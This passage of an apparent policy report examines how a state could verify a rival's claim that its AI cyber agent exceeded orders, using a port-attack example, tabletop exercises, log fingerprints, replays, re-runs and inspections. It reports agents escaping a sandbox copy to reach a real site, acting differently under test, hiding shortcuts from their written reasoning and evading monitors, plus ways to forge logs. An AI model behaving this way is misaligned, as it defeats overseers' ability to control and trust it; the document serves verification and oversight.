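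A written notice is less vulnerable to this than a telephone call. A president who takes a call may seem to be accepting an apology, but a technician can read a list of addresses without the public knowing. The governments could agree to keep receiving notices even when they have suspended all other talks. If that failed, the rival could send the list directly to the port.

Reporting agreements depend on each government finding out what has happened in its own country. Karson and Koh acknowledge that reporting systems in both the US and China are underdeveloped, and that this could cause confusion between the governments. They would still start now, because the channel is cheap, will take time to negotiate, and may come too late if the governments wait for perfect reporting. Both countries have done some groundwork. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes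 and epidemics, and the US standards center has agreements to test major developers' models before release.

But an agreement to test models does not guarantee that a company will tell the government when an agent escapes. The testing firm Irregular, for example, waited for its customers' comments before publishing its findings. A government that relied on such companies could honestly answer a rival's urgent question by saying it had no record of any incident. It should instead say whom it has asked, which records it has searched, and when it expects the remaining replies.

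## Crisis exercises with AI agents as the suspected attacker

No government has publicly received a notice like the one in the port example, so there is no record of how officials react to one. The nearest evidence comes from tabletop exercises, in which people take assigned roles and talk through an invented crisis, and from experiments that change one detail of a crisis and compare the responses. Several exercises have included an AI agent as a possible attacker, but none centered on a rival government's claim that its agent had acted without authorization.

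### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The research organization RAND ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants spent two hours playing members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven who had held senior posts as principals. The others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth run had government experience, but only one of the 12 participants in the third run did, and nine were junior analysts.

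In the first stage, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. Similar attacks have been reported around the world. Participants have to recommend a response although the government does not know who is responsible. In the second stage, set a week later, they receive confirmation that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. Nobody controls the agents, which have spread through the world's networks and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

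Participants' advice in the first stage depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspect | Response that participants favored | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and move to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, before it spreads | Necessary partner |

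They considered these responses mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China around Taiwan while asking it for close cooperation. They could agree on a few steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised. They also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive action. An operator that can show its agent has stopped would therefore remove one reason to retaliate, even if the victim still doubts its explanation.

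The port case belongs in both the first and the last row of the table. The rival state is the enemy because it launched the agent, but it is also a necessary partner because it has the credentials and server addresses that could help stop the agent. The port's government may lose that help if it treats the deletion as an act of war, but it may be giving an attacker time if it cooperates. RAND's participants did not face this choice, because the second stage did not identify any government as having launched the agents.

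### What participants wanted to ask and tell

Participants wanted a reliable way to learn who owned the agents and were interested in a way to tell whether an attack by an AI agent was an accident. Smith and colleagues discuss both as part of a US capability for rapidly analyzing AI models and cyberattacks, possibly in partnership with AI companies. Such a capability could help identify the agent but not its orders, so officials would still need to ask the suspected government some questions. The RAND report does not mention anyone proposing to ask Beijing whether one of its agents had exceeded orders.

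In all four runs, participants thought they would need China's cooperation against a rogue agent. They wanted Washington and Beijing to have set up a back channel beforehand, so that both would already be familiar with the danger. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis. Washington might therefore have to send Beijing a request for help and a warning on the same day.

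In one run, participants said they would need a secure alternative to ordinary telecommunications because the agents had probably compromised much of the world's network. The planned US–China channel for AI incidents would have the same problem if it ran over ordinary networks, since the agent that prompted a call could also block it or fake a message.

### A question that the exercise answered for its players

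The exercise did not test whether officials would believe a claim of lost control. Nobody made such a claim, and in the second stage the organizers told participants that they faced a rogue agent. The research team had deliberately emphasized loss of control because the potential danger was so large. This is a reasonable way to find out what officials would want when facing a rogue agent, but it leaves out the period in which they have to decide whether there is one. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, most of the equivalent information came from the operator, and a rival government would have had to decide whether to trust it.

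RAND may give participants a tool for rapid analysis and attribution in future runs of the exercise, which would show how much better officials do with good information. Those runs would still leave untested how officials respond when the information comes from the government they suspect.

### Exercises in Europe and Washington

RAND ran three exercises on a related problem with the UK AI Security Institute and the research institute Mila, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in each exercise. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. This scenario resembles the port attack less than RAND's American one does, because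 people were misusing the model and nobody had lost control of it.

The officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model, so they had to rely on the developer's account, which might be biased. They had some leverage over the developer, a domestic company that depended partly on their money, but a government would have much less over a rival's cyber command. The officials also found that acting against the developer meant admitting a failure of their own. An honest government with a runaway agent would also be reluctant to admit failure, and might delay its notice or leave things out even though it had given no secret order.

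Without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, the officials debated what they were facing when they could have been responding. They also discussed whether to share intelligence about the threat only with close allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. They found that giving the organizations most at risk specific, practical information was more useful than issuing broad warnings or staying silent. This finding supports sending a rival the agent's addresses and account names first, though the officials were not discussing such messages.

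The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran an exercise in Washington in April 2025 that left the facts more ambiguous and included the rival among the roles. Participants received unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference. Some played the CIA or the State Department, and others played China. One participant, Peter Huang, said, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual." The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) mentions that teams struggled with how to verify intelligence, but not what the China players told the Americans or whether anyone believed them.

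The institute held another exercise in June 2025. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, write that the two exercises revealed a gap in people's knowledge and perception of what a loss of control could lead to. In August 2026, after the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, the institute wrote in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) that the exercises had shown monitoring and response lagging well behind what models can do. These are the organizers' judgments about general readiness. They suggest that officials would struggle with a state's claim that its AI agent acted without authorization, but they don't show whether officials would be too trusting or too suspicious.

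### Experiments on accidents and deliberate attacks

Searches found no controlled experiment that described the same foreign attack to some people as an AI agent's error, to others as human error, and to others as deliberate. The closest is a survey experiment about military aircraft. In February 2016, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, gave 1,761 Americans a description of a tense dispute with China over the East China Sea. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions, then asked how far the United States should go to assert its claims:

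| Version | Share willing to use military force |
|---|---|
| No incident | 40% |
| China deliberately shoots down a US plane, killing the pilot | 64% |
| A Chinese plane flies dangerously close and nearly hits a US plane | 46% |
| The same maneuver ends in a collision that kills the US pilot | 58% |
| A US pilot dies in a storm on a routine exercise | No significant rise over no incident |

The deliberate attack raised support for force by 24 percentage points, and the collision raised it by 12 points over the near miss. The collision resembles an AI agent overreaching during a real operation, since China chose the risky maneuver but may not have chosen the crash. The storm is a poor comparison for a rival's machine error because China played no part in it.

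The collision did not change people's views of China's military intentions, but it made them more willing to use force. An operator may therefore fail to calm a crisis by proving it meant no harm. Even if the port's public believed the rival minister completely, the damage might still increase support for retaliation. The shares for the deliberate attack and the collision are only six points apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 350 people in each group.

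The survey did not test an apology or an explanation from China. Dafoe and colleagues argue from historical cases, including the Belgrade bombing, that public apologies have reduced tension after such incidents. They attribute this to national honor, because an apology lets the injured side hold back from retaliating without losing face. Claiming that an action was unauthorized, without apologizing for it, might therefore calm the public less than the minister expects.

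The amount of harm may also affect whether people believe it was unintended. *Inferring Intentions from Consequences* (Chu, Holmes and Traven, 2020) found in two survey experiments that people were more likely to consider a wartime action intentional if its consequences were morally bad than if they were good, even though the actions were otherwise identical. The scenarios involved civilian casualties and damage to heritage sites. A state's claim that its agent acted without authorization may therefore be hardest to believe when the agent has done the most damage, which is also when an honest government most needs people to believe it.

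Other experiments concern uncertainty about who attacked. Jardine, Porter and Shandler, in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, had 2,025 Americans choose between responses to cyberattacks. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a typical question, in which intelligence agencies might be 70% certain that China was responsible in one scenario and 40% certain that the United Kingdom was responsible in the other. Respondents supported retaliation less when the agencies were less certain, but the effect depended on the suspect. Hedgecock and Sukin, in *Responding to Uncertainty*, argue that the certainty and timing of attribution matter more for escalation than whether the attack was cyber or physical, or how much damage it did.

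An operator removes this uncertainty by admitting that the agent was its own. These findings suggest that the admission could increase public support for retaliation, unless the explanation that comes with it reduces support by more. Neither experiment measured the net effect.

### When the accident is one's own

One experiment included an accident with military AI, but its players were on the side that owned the weapon. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 214 national security experts into 48 teams advising the US president during a crisis near Taiwan. Each team first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had trained. In the next move, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired, causing casualties among the Chinese maritime militia. The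 researchers told every team that the weapon had not performed as intended, and varied whether China then sought to escalate or to keep the status quo.

The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no significant effect on what teams recommended in the first move, but China's posture affected their response to the accident. A victim's first reaction may therefore influence how an honest operator behaves, including whether it keeps cooperating. The American teams knew that the misfire was unintended, and no team had to decide, as China, whether to believe that it was.

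### What a few games can establish

A small exercise can show that a plan is missing or that two sensible responses conflict. RAND needed only a few groups to find that the best response to China would ruin the best response to a rogue agent. But a small exercise can't show how often real officials would choose either response. RAND's 50 participants produced only four discussions, and people in the same room influence one another. The organizers also changed the scenario slightly between runs and had no comparison group. All the participants were advising Washington, so the results provide little evidence of how Beijing would interpret the same attack.

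Even a few games can provide better evidence about causes if the organizers change only one thing. Lin-Greenberg, who explains this method in War on the Rocks, had teams respond to the loss of a military aircraft that was either crewed or a drone. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) reports early results from seven teams. All three that lost a crewed aircraft approved military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the crew made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to strike anyway, the chance that those three would be the ones that lost a crewed aircraft is 1 in 35. That is fairly strong evidence that losing a crew mattered, but seven teams are too few to estimate how much.

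### An exercise that would test the claim

To test an unauthorized-action claim, organizers could have one team play the port's government and another, in a separate room, play the rival. Before each game, the organizers would randomly decide whether the agent had deleted the backups against its orders or the rival had secretly ordered the deletion, and tell only the rival team. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which simulated nuclear crises with AI models as players, offers a precedent. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* describes how Payne's program occasionally replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

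The rival team should write its own messages. If every port team read the same script, the organizers would learn how persuasive the script was, but not whether anyone could tell a true claim from a false one. The truth also has to affect what the rival can send, so an honest team would have genuine records, while a guilty one would have to forge them without knowing which of the agent's actions the port had recorded. Both should lose points for revealing targets or software flaws, so honest teams also have a reason to keep secrets.

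The organizers would also vary the evidence that the rival may offer:

| Evidence allowed | Honest rival | Guilty rival |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | Explains what happened | Invents an accident |
| Statement and technical details | Lists the agent's addresses, accounts and files | Decides which real details to give up |
| Statement, details and records | Sends its orders and activity log, with secrets removed | Sends forged orders and an edited log |

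The port team would write down its estimate of the chance of an accident before the rival's statement, after it, and after any further evidence. It would then choose from a fixed list of responses, ranging from asking more questions to retaliating. The organizers should tell every port team that half of the games involve an accident, so that teams start from the same estimate. Only after the final decision should the organizers reveal whether there was an accident.

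The important comparison is between games with honest rivals and games with guilty ones. Records are worth demanding if they make port teams trust honest rivals more and guilty ones less. If they raise trust in both equally, they reassure the port team without helping it tell which kind of rival it faces. Rival teams should also be free to say nothing, so that the games show how often honest and guilty teams choose to make the claim. Dividing one rate by the other would give a rough likelihood ratio for the claim, but only as a starting point, because players risk much less than governments do.

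Such an exercise would need many teams. Suppose organizers recruited 48 port teams, as many as Lamparth and colleagues had, and gave half of them only a statement and the other half a statement and records. They would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 30% retaliation rate in one half and a 70% rate in the other. To have the same chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 60%, they would need about 84 teams in total.

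AI models could play thousands of games cheaply, but they may be poor substitutes for officials. When Lamparth and colleagues had OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o simulate the human teams, it made no significant difference whether the simulated players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths". Newer models may do better, but organizers would need to compare them with human teams before relying on the results.

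## A worked example of checking the claim and asking for reassurance

Suppose State A sends an AI agent into the network of a company that runs a port in State B. The agent is meant to collect information about shipping, but one night it erases the scheduling data, which the port uses to decide which ship goes to which berth and when. The port closes for three days. State A admits the agent was its own but says the agent exceeded its orders. This is the attack from the two ministers' telephone call with a few details changed, and all the details are invented.

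The port company recorded about half of the 4,000 actions the agent took in its network. State B's analysts put the chance of an accident at 33%, assuming that one such incident in five is an accident, that honest states always make this claim, and that half of attackers make it too. They then list the five statements in the claim and the evidence that would help check each one.

| Statement | Best evidence | How it could mislead | Secrets it exposes | Doubt that remains |
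|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent was State A's | State A names servers, accounts and files that State B found but never published | State A could be covering for an ally, or a hijacker could have used its servers | Servers that other operations may share | Who was controlling the agent that night |
| These were its orders | Instructions and permissions in a log that State A fingerprinted early, and an exact replay | The log may have been false from the start | Targets, methods and the wording of orders | Orders that nobody wrote down |
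| The act departed from them | The orders set beside the agent's actions, and re-runs of the mission | The agent may behave differently when it notices a test | What the agent can do and how it fails | Whether a vague order allowed the deletion |
| No person approved or exploited it | Separate interviews with staff, and records of logins and messages | Staff may have agreed on a story | Names, the chain of command and gaps in monitoring | A spoken order, or an officer who watched and did nothing |
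| It has stopped and will not recur | Canceled credentials, silence from the known servers, and re-runs under new permissions | A dormant copy looks the same as no copy | How the command controls its agents | Copies that State A doesn't know about |

### Matching the two sets of records

State B should copy the port's damaged disks before anyone rebuilds them, because the repair will destroy evidence. State A should do the same with the servers that ran the agent. Each government then sends the other a fingerprint of its records, a short code that will expose any later change. State A hands over its log of what the agent did in the port only after this exchange. If State B showed its records first, State A could write a log to fit them. If State B sent no fingerprint, State A could accuse it of altering its records to create a mismatch.

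Next, the analysts have to align the clocks, which may differ by seconds or minutes. They pick a few events that both sides must have recorded, such as a login, and use them to calculate the difference. Then they look for actions that the port recorded and State A left out.

Suppose State A has removed five incriminating actions from its log. If the port had a 50% chance of recording each action, the chance that it missed all five is (1/2)^5, or about 3%. If State A needed to remove only one action, the chance that the port missed it is 50%. As in the Hugging Face case, even a perfect match between State A's log and the port's records would not show what anyone had told the agent to do.

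### What a fingerprint proves

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone who repeats the calculation on the same file gets the same string, but changing one letter produces a completely different one. Nobody can work back from the string to the file, so State A can send the fingerprint of a secret log within hours and keep the log itself. State A should add random characters to the file first, because orders are short and State B could otherwise guess the wording, calculate the fingerprint of each guess and look for a match.

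*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a similar system for companies that run AI agents. An early fingerprint proves that a record existed by a certain time and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record was true or complete. The threats listed in the paper include unlogged communication channels and forged records of the agent's tool use.

The agent may also have changed the log before anyone fingerprinted it. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. If the agent altered its log at 01:50 and State A calculated the fingerprint at 02:30, the altered log would pass every later check. A dishonest government could also fingerprint two logs, one true and one false, and produce whichever suited it. State B can prevent this by accepting only one fingerprint for each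 operation.

State A's log probably covers other operations as well. *Right to History* (2026) describes a way to reveal only some entries, using a method that already helps protect websites' security certificates. A computer combines the fingerprints of the entries in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one fingerprint remains. State A can then show a single entry with a few of the intermediate fingerprints, and State B can confirm that the entry belongs to the log without seeing the rest. For a log of 80 million events, the proof is about 3 kilobytes. If the entries are numbered in order, State B can also see how many State A has withheld.

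*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI data centers under an agreement between rival states. Devices on the cables would fingerprint all data entering or leaving. The operator would keep the data, and the other state would hold only the fingerprints. That state could later pick some fingerprints, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a separate secure facility for checking. By the paper's calculation, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching an operator that has misreported 0.1% of its records.

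Random checks are much worse at finding one secret order. In a log of 40,000 entries, 3,200 checks would include a particular entry only 8% of the time. State B should therefore ask for every instruction and every change of permissions rather than a sample. Cankaya and colleagues' design also limits hidden messages leaving the data center but not those entering it, so an officer could hide a one-line order in ordinary-looking input. They think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but nobody has tested one yet.

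### Certificates from the hardware

Some processors can certify which software they are running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware measures the software when it starts and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Someone elsewhere can check the signature. State A could use such a certificate to show that the software it gave to inspectors was the software that ran on the night. The measurement would not include an order that an officer typed an hour after launch.

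State A also owns the machines, which is a serious problem for this method. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that someone with physical access to certain processors can extract the signing key and forge the certificates. According to SecurityWeek, Intel and AMD consider attacks that need physical access outside the scope of their products' protection. That limit may suit many commercial customers, but here State B suspects the machines' owner.

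*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that certification of this kind needs more research before governments can rely on it to verify AI agreements. It calls Nvidia's H100 the most relevant chip at present because the protection is on the AI chip itself. If State A's cyber command ran the agent on ordinary servers, State B would have no certificate to examine. If State B gets a certificate at all, it should treat it as minor supporting evidence.

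### Replaying the night's run

An exact replay can test whether the orders in the log are the ones the agent received, because a language model's output depends on its whole input. An inspector can give the same model the recorded orders and the port's recorded responses, then compare its output with the log. If State A had changed "erase the schedule" to "copy the schedule" in the log, the model's output would almost certainly differ from the recorded output.

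Until recently, the main obstacle was that a model can give slightly different results for the same input. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that these differences are nearly always predictable. Runs matched to the last bit if they used the same chip type, software, settings and number of requests processed together. The exceptions were some models with compressed weights, whose software added numbers in an order that varied from run to run. Cankaya also reproduced the results of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, so an inspector might not need State A's hardware.

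State A would need to have logged these conditions at the time, including the random numbers the model used to choose its words. The inspector would not need to recalculate everything. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system in which the operator fingerprints a model's intermediate results and a checker later recalculates only the parts it selects.

State A could still try to get around a replay by running the agent with innocent orders until one run erased a schedule, then submitting that log. But the log would also have to match some 2,000 actions in the port's records, down to file names and times, and State A wouldn't know which actions those were. A better trick would be to train the agent to erase any port schedule it found, and then send it in with an innocent instruction. The replay would match perfectly because the order to erase schedules was in the model's training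 and not in the log.

### Re-running the mission 200 times

Re-runs may expose that trick. Inspectors give the agent the same mission many times, starting fresh each time in a sealed copy of the port's network, rather than reproducing one night. They keep the instructions and permissions the same but let the agent's random choices vary. They also check the model's fingerprint so that State A can't substitute a better-behaved version.

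Suppose that the agent never erases the schedule in 200 re-runs. If it did so in 1.5% of missions, the chance of 200 clean runs would be 0.985 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 5%. The true rate is therefore probably below about 1.5%. (Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same answer.)

This result does not prove that State A is lying. If the agent erases a schedule once in 1,000 missions, 200 re-runs will miss the problem 82% of the time. A cyber command that ran 500 such missions in a year would still have a 39% chance of at least one incident.

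If the agent erases the schedule in three of the 200 re-runs, the true rate is probably between 0.3% and 4.3%. State B knows the agent can do this under the orders it has seen, so an accident is possible. But the inspectors cannot tell from the re-runs whether somebody gave a different order on the night, or whether State A knew the rate and counted on it. If the agent erases the schedule in 150 re-runs, the inspectors should ask what State A trained it to do.

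An agent may also behave differently if it detects that it is in a re-run. OpenAI has found its models reasoning more often about how someone might be testing or supervising them, and warns that this reasoning may not stay visible in what they write. State A's agent might behave well in all 200 re-runs because it has detected the test. Or it might assume that nothing in the copy is real and erase schedules more freely than it would in a working port.

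The copy also has to be cut off from outside networks. In an experiment by the safety research company Trajectory Labs, about 40 agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon were given an impossible task and told never to give up. They probed the real website of the research institute Epoch AI, so the two organizations moved the test to a local copy. 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that some agents noticed they were on a copy, looked up the real site's address and reconnected to it. If inspectors left their copy connected in the same way, State A's agent could close the port a second time.

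### What the agent wrote

The log should also contain the agent's written reasoning. If the agent wrote "I was told only to copy this" just before erasing the schedule, that would be good evidence that it departed from its orders. State B should give much less weight to the absence of such a remark.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that wording about shortcuts fell by 61% during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access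 to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

This was a small run and not part of any model Google released, so the percentages may not apply to other agents. But anyone who had judged that model by its reasoning alone would have concluded that it was becoming more honest while it was taking more shortcuts. A cyber command could cause the same problem without meaning to deceive anyone, for example by penalizing agents that wrote about breaking rules. Inspectors should ask how State A trained its agent before they draw conclusions from reasoning that doesn't mention breaking rules.

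Newer models may make this harder. TNW (2026) reports that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. The blog post *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

The agent's actions are often better evidence than its explanation. If it searched for the backups and erased them before erasing the schedule, it was probably trying to make the loss permanent, whatever it wrote. State B would still not know whether a person had given the agent that aim.

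### Questions for people

Fingerprints and replays can't rule out that someone approved the deletion in an unrecorded conversation, so investigators have to question the people who were there.

Malik and colleagues argue that a written statement is easy to fabricate, while a witness who gives false testimony has to keep the story consistent under follow-up questions. They propose closed hearings for a country's own legislators but concede that they know of no direct test of the idea in secret oversight. Inspectors could use the same approach with the officers in the port case. As soon as possible, they would separately interview the duty officer, the technician and the analyst who received the stolen data, asking each about small details, such as which alert appeared first and who was in the room. Inspectors should be as wary of accounts that match word for word as of accounts that conflict.

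State B can also check whether anyone exploited the closure. If State A's shipping companies had moved their cargo to another port the day before, an accident would look much less likely. State B's intelligence services can look for such evidence without State A's permission, though they may not be able to publish what they find.

### An inspector whom both sides accept

Most of these checks require someone to see State A's secrets without passing them to State B. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes ideal verification as showing that a state follows the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. In the port case, the two governments might choose a small team of inspectors from a neutral country. The team would examine the orders, the log and the model in State A, and the damaged disks in State B, but would report only its answers to agreed questions. One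 question should be whether anyone saw the deletion under way and let it continue, which the outside review of the Hugging Face attack did not cover.

Published plans for checking AI use between states have a different purpose. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six layers of verification:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
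- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

These verification methods were designed for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. An agent could erase a port's schedule with far less computing power, so a system built this way might never detect it. Many of the technical layers do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. Interviews and whistleblower programs could start much sooner, but their value depends on how loyal staff are and how well they can lie.

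In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that on-site inspections can often replace technical methods that are not ready. But a cyber command would probably resist a permanent right of inspection. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons to face severe political challenges. State A might agree more readily to one inspection of one operation, particularly if the alternative were sanctions.

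### From 33% to 83%

Suppose the fingerprint matches, the replay reproduces the log, and the officers' accounts are consistent. State B's analysts judge that this combined result is ten times as likely after an accident as after a deliberate attack, a likelihood ratio of 10. They had initially put the chance of an accident at 33%, or odds of 1 to 2. Multiplying by 10 gives odds of 10 to 2, or a chance of about 83%, which leaves roughly a one-in-six chance that State A ordered the attack.

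The analysts should estimate how likely an attacker would be to pass both the log match and the replay, and use that single figure. Both tests use State A's log, and a government skilled enough to forge a log that passed one might well pass the other. Counting them as two separate results, each with a ratio of 10, would wrongly raise the chance to 98%.

They should also decide in advance how to interpret a failure to produce the evidence. If 60% of honest governments and 6% of attackers could pass these checks, an honest government would again be 10 times as likely to pass as an attacker. A failure would lower the probability that the incident was an accident from 33% to about 18%. Most failures would come from attackers, but 40% of honest governments would also fail because they had kept poor records or could not reveal them.

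### Reasonable demands, from the first hours to the first months

State B should ask for help even if it does not yet believe State A, because the early demands are useful whether or not the claim is true. The later demands depend more on what the investigation finds.

| When | What State B can reasonably demand | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Within hours | Stop the agent, cancel its credentials, send its addresses, accounts and file names, and help restore the schedule | The agent may still be doing damage |
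| Within days | Preserve and fingerprint the records, and name an official who can answer questions | Logs expire and people's memories fade |
| Within weeks | Let an outside team check the logs, replay the run, re-run the mission and interview staff | The two governments need time to agree on inspectors and questions |
| Within months | Pay for the damage, hold the responsible people to account and change the rules for launching agents | These should fit the cause that the inspectors find |

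In the first hours, State A may be able to send a copy of the port's schedule as well as a list of addresses. Its agent was there to collect information, so it may have copied the schedule before erasing it. Returning that copy could reopen the port sooner, but the port's staff should first compare it with ships' own booking papers, in case it is incomplete or someone has changed it.

The order to preserve records should cover the exact version of the model, the agent's notes, its permissions, and messages between staff. If State A routinely deletes its operational logs after 30 days, for example, it should suspend that rule, even if it refuses to show the logs to anyone. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that a group of US state attorneys general similarly instructed OpenAI to preserve its records after the Hugging Face attack. The named official needs enough authority to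 get answers from the cyber command.

The outside review should begin within weeks, even if the inspectors need longer to finish. They can publish the result of the log comparison while the re-runs continue. State B can also ask State A to keep the same kind of agent out of civilian networks until the review ends. State A could agree without admitting its explanation was wrong.

The changes State A makes after the review should address the cause of the deletion. If the agent misread a vague order, State A could require commanders to list permitted actions and could remove the agent's ability to delete files. If an officer watched the deletion and did nothing, clearer orders would not help, and State B could reasonably expect State A to discipline the officer and put a second person on duty. Just Security recommends that the US government test AI agents in realistic simulated networks, and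 that senior officials certify them as fit for use, before private firms use them in cyber operations. It also recommends that the program limit targets to those where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk. State B could ask State A to adopt similar rules for its cyber command.

Inspectors can test the new rules by re-running the mission under them. Another 200 clean runs would again show only that the rate was probably below 1.5%. They would need about 3,000 clean runs to show that it was probably below 0.1%. Taking away the agent's permission to delete files is quicker and gives State B more confidence, provided the agent can't find a way around the restriction.

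State A can pay before the two states agree about intent, because it is likely to owe compensation either way. An early payment would help the port, but State B should not have to drop its questions in return.

### What State A may fairly refuse

State A can reasonably refuse to hand over the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because State B could use them to run the agent itself and turn it against other countries. Inspectors can do the replay and the re-runs on sealed computers, and State B needs only the results and the fingerprint of the weights.

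State A may also withhold records of unrelated operations, the names of junior officers and software flaws that the agent did not use in the port. It can often offer something in their place. For example, it could show the officers' names to inspectors and only their ranks to State B, and it could use the method in *Right to History* to reveal the port entries without the rest of the log. State B has a stronger claim to learn about the flaw that let the agent in, because other intruders could use it until the port company fixes it.

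Some refusals are much harder to justify. State A has no good reason to conceal that a copy of the agent is still running in the port, or to destroy records while the dispute continues. It may withhold the operation's orders from State B, but if it also withholds them from an inspector it helped choose, it can't expect anyone to accept what it says about them.

Baker and colleagues note that inspectors of nuclear programs may presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate. That presumption is fairer when the state has agreed to inspections in advance. State A has made no such promise, so if it refuses, State B should lower its estimate that the claim is true but not treat the refusal as a confession.

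State B will have secrets too. The port's full records would show State A which of its actions the defenders can detect and how the network is laid out. State B may give those records only to the inspectors, in which case it would struggle to justify demanding unlimited access in return.

### When the agent does more damage

If the agent had only copied shipping records, State B could reasonably ask State A to remove the agent, list what it had taken and explain any departure from its orders. An international inspection would be disproportionate to the harm, and State A would be unlikely to agree to one over ordinary spying. The three-day closure justifies the full set of demands because it disrupted civilian trade and the port could not have prevented it by tolerating routine espionage.

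Suppose instead that two ships had collided because the schedule was missing, and 20 sailors had died. State B could then reasonably ask that its own investigators attend interviews, that senior commanders testify, and that State A suspend all similar agents until the review was complete. It could also ask to be 95% sure that the incident was an accident, rather than 83%, before accepting the explanation. Starting from 33%, that would take evidence 38 times as likely after an accident as after an attack, compared with 10 times for 83%. State A might have to reveal secrets that it could fairly have kept after a three-day closure.

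A second incident should also lead to stronger demands, even if it does less damage. If State A has promised that no agent can delete files without an officer's approval, and another agent erases a schedule six months later, either the new rule failed or an officer approved the deletion. State B should ask for the approval record first.
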